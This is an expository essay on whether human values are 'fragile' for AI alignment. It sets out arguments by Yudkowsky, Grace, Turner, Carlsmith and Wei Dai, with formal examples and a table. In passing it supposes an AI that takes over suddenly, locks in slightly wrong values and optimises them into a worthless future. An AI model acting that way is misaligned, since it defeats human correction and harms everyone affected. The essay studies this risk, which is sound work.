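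This effect can be large even when mistakes are very rare. Suppose a description scores all but one in a billion options accurately, and gives the exceptions scores that are far too high. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random options will meet an exception about one time in a million. Someone who searches a trillion options will find about 1,000 exceptions and choose one of them. Someone who instead chooses at random from the top 1% of options has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing an exception, however many options there are, but will probably miss the very best ones. So L(y), and therefore Kₑ, depends on what the reader can do and how hard the reader searches.

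### The claim that value is fragile

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future not shaped by goals that reliably inherit the detail of human morality will contain almost nothing of worth. A mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the desire not to repeat the same thing, might replay one superb experience until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery and love, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would give itself those feelings without discovering anything. Or a machine might make genuine discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this is possible. "A single blow and all value shatters", he wrote, adding that only some blows would do this.

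Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. Most possible agents, he says, would explore efficiently for a while and then repeat the best thing they had found.

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) compares human values to a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, and Kₑ stays at that length for any tolerance short of total loss. The encyclopedia entry on complexity of value likewise suggests that 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might produce 0% of the value instead of 95%.

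A reader of the debate replied that values might be more like an address book, where losing one number leaves the others working. Neither comparison is evidence about human values. A description can also be easy to damage and still have a good short approximation. Deleting 50 bytes from a working program usually breaks it, but a programmer can often write a version 50 bytes shorter that keeps most of what the original did. Values could therefore be fragile in Yudkowsky's sense even if Kₑ is low. This fragility matters most when nobody chooses which parts to leave out, as when an AI learns a description from examples that happen not to cover something important.

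### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, wasn't convinced. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, she points out that the standard examples involve a person who writes down a definition of value and forgets something like consciousness, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Machine learning can produce slightly wrong faces, but they are mostly very facelike. Grace expects that a learned account of human flourishing would likewise be much closer to right than a hand-written one. Even a hand-written one might be quite good if 100 people worked on it for 100 years.

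The MIRI summary does include an example in which no value is missing. Its aliens have boredom, but at a much lower setting, so they keep replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. A setting that is wrong enough could therefore be as bad as an omission.

A more serious weakness of the face comparison is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful optimiser would look for the highest-scoring one. Soares responded that he wanted to see whether the image the machine rates as most facelike looks human. When researchers search without restrictions for the image that most strongly activates part of a recognition network, they tend to get noise. Grace's defenders say this misses her point that learned models don't leave out important features. They seem right about that, but a model can include every feature and still give its top score to something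 strange.

Grace also questions the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first set of values forever. If people can keep correcting AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than the systems gain influence. Small errors can then be fixed, just as someone who has nine digits of a phone number right and knows which one is missing can get through within ten calls. Corporations and political processes already have aims that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure keep them partly in check. Even if correction eventually stopped, the result might be a wonderful future that falls short of the best one. If the best possible future were a million times as good as the present, losing 99.9% of its value would still leave a future 1,000 times as good as today.

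Alex Turner reviewed the exchange and thought that people were arguing about different claims. Fragility measures how sensitive an outcome is to a change in someone's goals, so it depends on which changes one considers and on what happens next. A small error might be harmless in a society of many limited AI systems but disastrous in a single maximiser. Turner also thought that Grace's points about correction were relevant to the danger from AI but not to Yudkowsky's original claim that the future will be good only if something that shares our values steers it.

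Turner mentions a guarantee that if a description scores every available option within ε of its true value, the option it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best. This is because the description can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. A description that is never off by more than 1% of the attainable value therefore loses at most 2%, however hard anyone optimises it. Value is fragile only when the description is badly wrong about some available option. Leaving out consciousness is such an error, because it barely affects scores in a world full of people but gives top scores to some worlds with no conscious beings.

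### Small differences between people

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the argument wouldn't apply to other people. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky's standards would rate those futures as nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering, agree about most everyday cases. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might define pleasure slightly differently, and each would then consider the other's universe a waste.

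Carlsmith calls the idea that people would agree after enough reflection a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Taken to the extreme, the argument for fragility implies that you can trust only your present self, since even reading a book might change your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that maximised paperclips. If so, some differences in values are survivable even under extreme optimisation, and anyone making the argument needs to explain why an AI's differences wouldn't be.

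He also suggests that much of the danger comes from assuming that the universe has a dictator at all. People with different values live together now partly because none of them has that much power. This is limited comfort if AI upsets that balance of power, because a world shared by many AIs could still contain nothing people care about.

### Evidence for a cliff or a slope

In Yudkowsky's view, value drops sharply when a description gets slightly worse, while in Grace's it declines gradually. Researchers could compare the two views by training a model to predict what people value, searching increasingly hard for the options it scores highest, and asking people who had no part in the training to rate the results. Ratings that level off would support Grace's view, while ratings that collapse as the model's scores keep rising would support Yudkowsky's. Repeating this with progressively smaller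 descriptions would trace part of the curve of Kₑ. It would also help to know whether the models omit some values or weight them slightly wrong.

Another test would be to ask people to describe in detail what they would do with enormous resources after time to reflect, and ask others to judge how much value those futures contain. If people with different moral views broadly approved of the futures, that would be evidence that moderate differences in values do little harm.

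These tests all use far less optimisation than Yudkowsky has in mind. A collapse in a small experiment would be fairly strong evidence for fragility, but success would be weaker evidence against it, because a search of a few million options won't turn up errors that occur once in a trillion.

### Values that keep growing with resources

Wei Dai pointed out that complex values can lead to a simple future. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human plus a wish to fill the universe with pleasure, which matters to it far more than everything else. While it can't fulfill that wish, the alien behaves much like a person. If it had a superintelligent AI that shared its values, the universe would become very simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

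Humans might be somewhat like this. Most desires, such as the desire for friends, are limited, and a galaxy's resources would easily satisfy them. If only a few values can be satisfied further as resources grow, those few will account for nearly all the value of a large future, and an AI with only those values might achieve almost everything people want. Dai noted that this argument assumes values add up, and he wasn't sure whether human values do.

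Suppose a person has 20 values, each of which takes 50,000 bits to describe. One unit of resources fully satisfies each of the first 18, for ten points apiece. The other two give a point for every unit, without limit. Describing all 20 values takes a million bits, and describing only the two without a limit takes 100,000.

| How values combine | Units of resources | Points with all 20 described | Points with only two described | Loss |
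|---|---|---|---|---|
| they add | 20 | 182 | 20 | 89% |
| they add | 1,000,000 | 1,000,162 | 1,000,000 | 0.016% |
| they multiply | 1,000,000 | 999,982 | 0 | 100% |

When values are additive, the short description does poorly on a small budget but almost perfectly on a large one. Dai suggested weighing the loss from using the short description against the risk of mistakes in working out the full set of values. A loss of 0.016% would be well worth accepting if describing all 20 values carried a 1% risk of disaster.

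In the last row, the total is the points from the two growing values multiplied by the degree to which each of the other 18 is satisfied. The short description leaves out those 18, so the total is zero. Even if all 18 were 90% satisfied as a side effect, the total would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, of the possible value.

Yudkowsky's examples fit this row. Consciousness seems to multiply the value of a discovery or a friendship, and variety may do the same for pleasure. Other values, such as a fondness for snorkelling, seem to add value instead. If three of the 18 multiply and 15 add, a description has to include those three and the two growing values, which takes 250,000 bits and loses about 0.01%. Dai also anticipated this, and said that a description would have to include values that interact in such ways. A short description could still work if few values multiply and its author knows which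 ones.

A further condition is that ignoring a value must not do unlimited harm. People may want only a limited amount of justice, but a galaxy could contain any amount of injustice. If each unit used for the two growing values also created something people abhor, and that subtracted two points, the million-unit future would be worth minus a million points.

It would be hard to learn from people's present behaviour which of their values keep growing. The person in the example has 20 units to spend and puts 18 into values that will hardly matter on a larger scale. Dai's alien similarly leads an ordinary life until it gets the chance to do something else.
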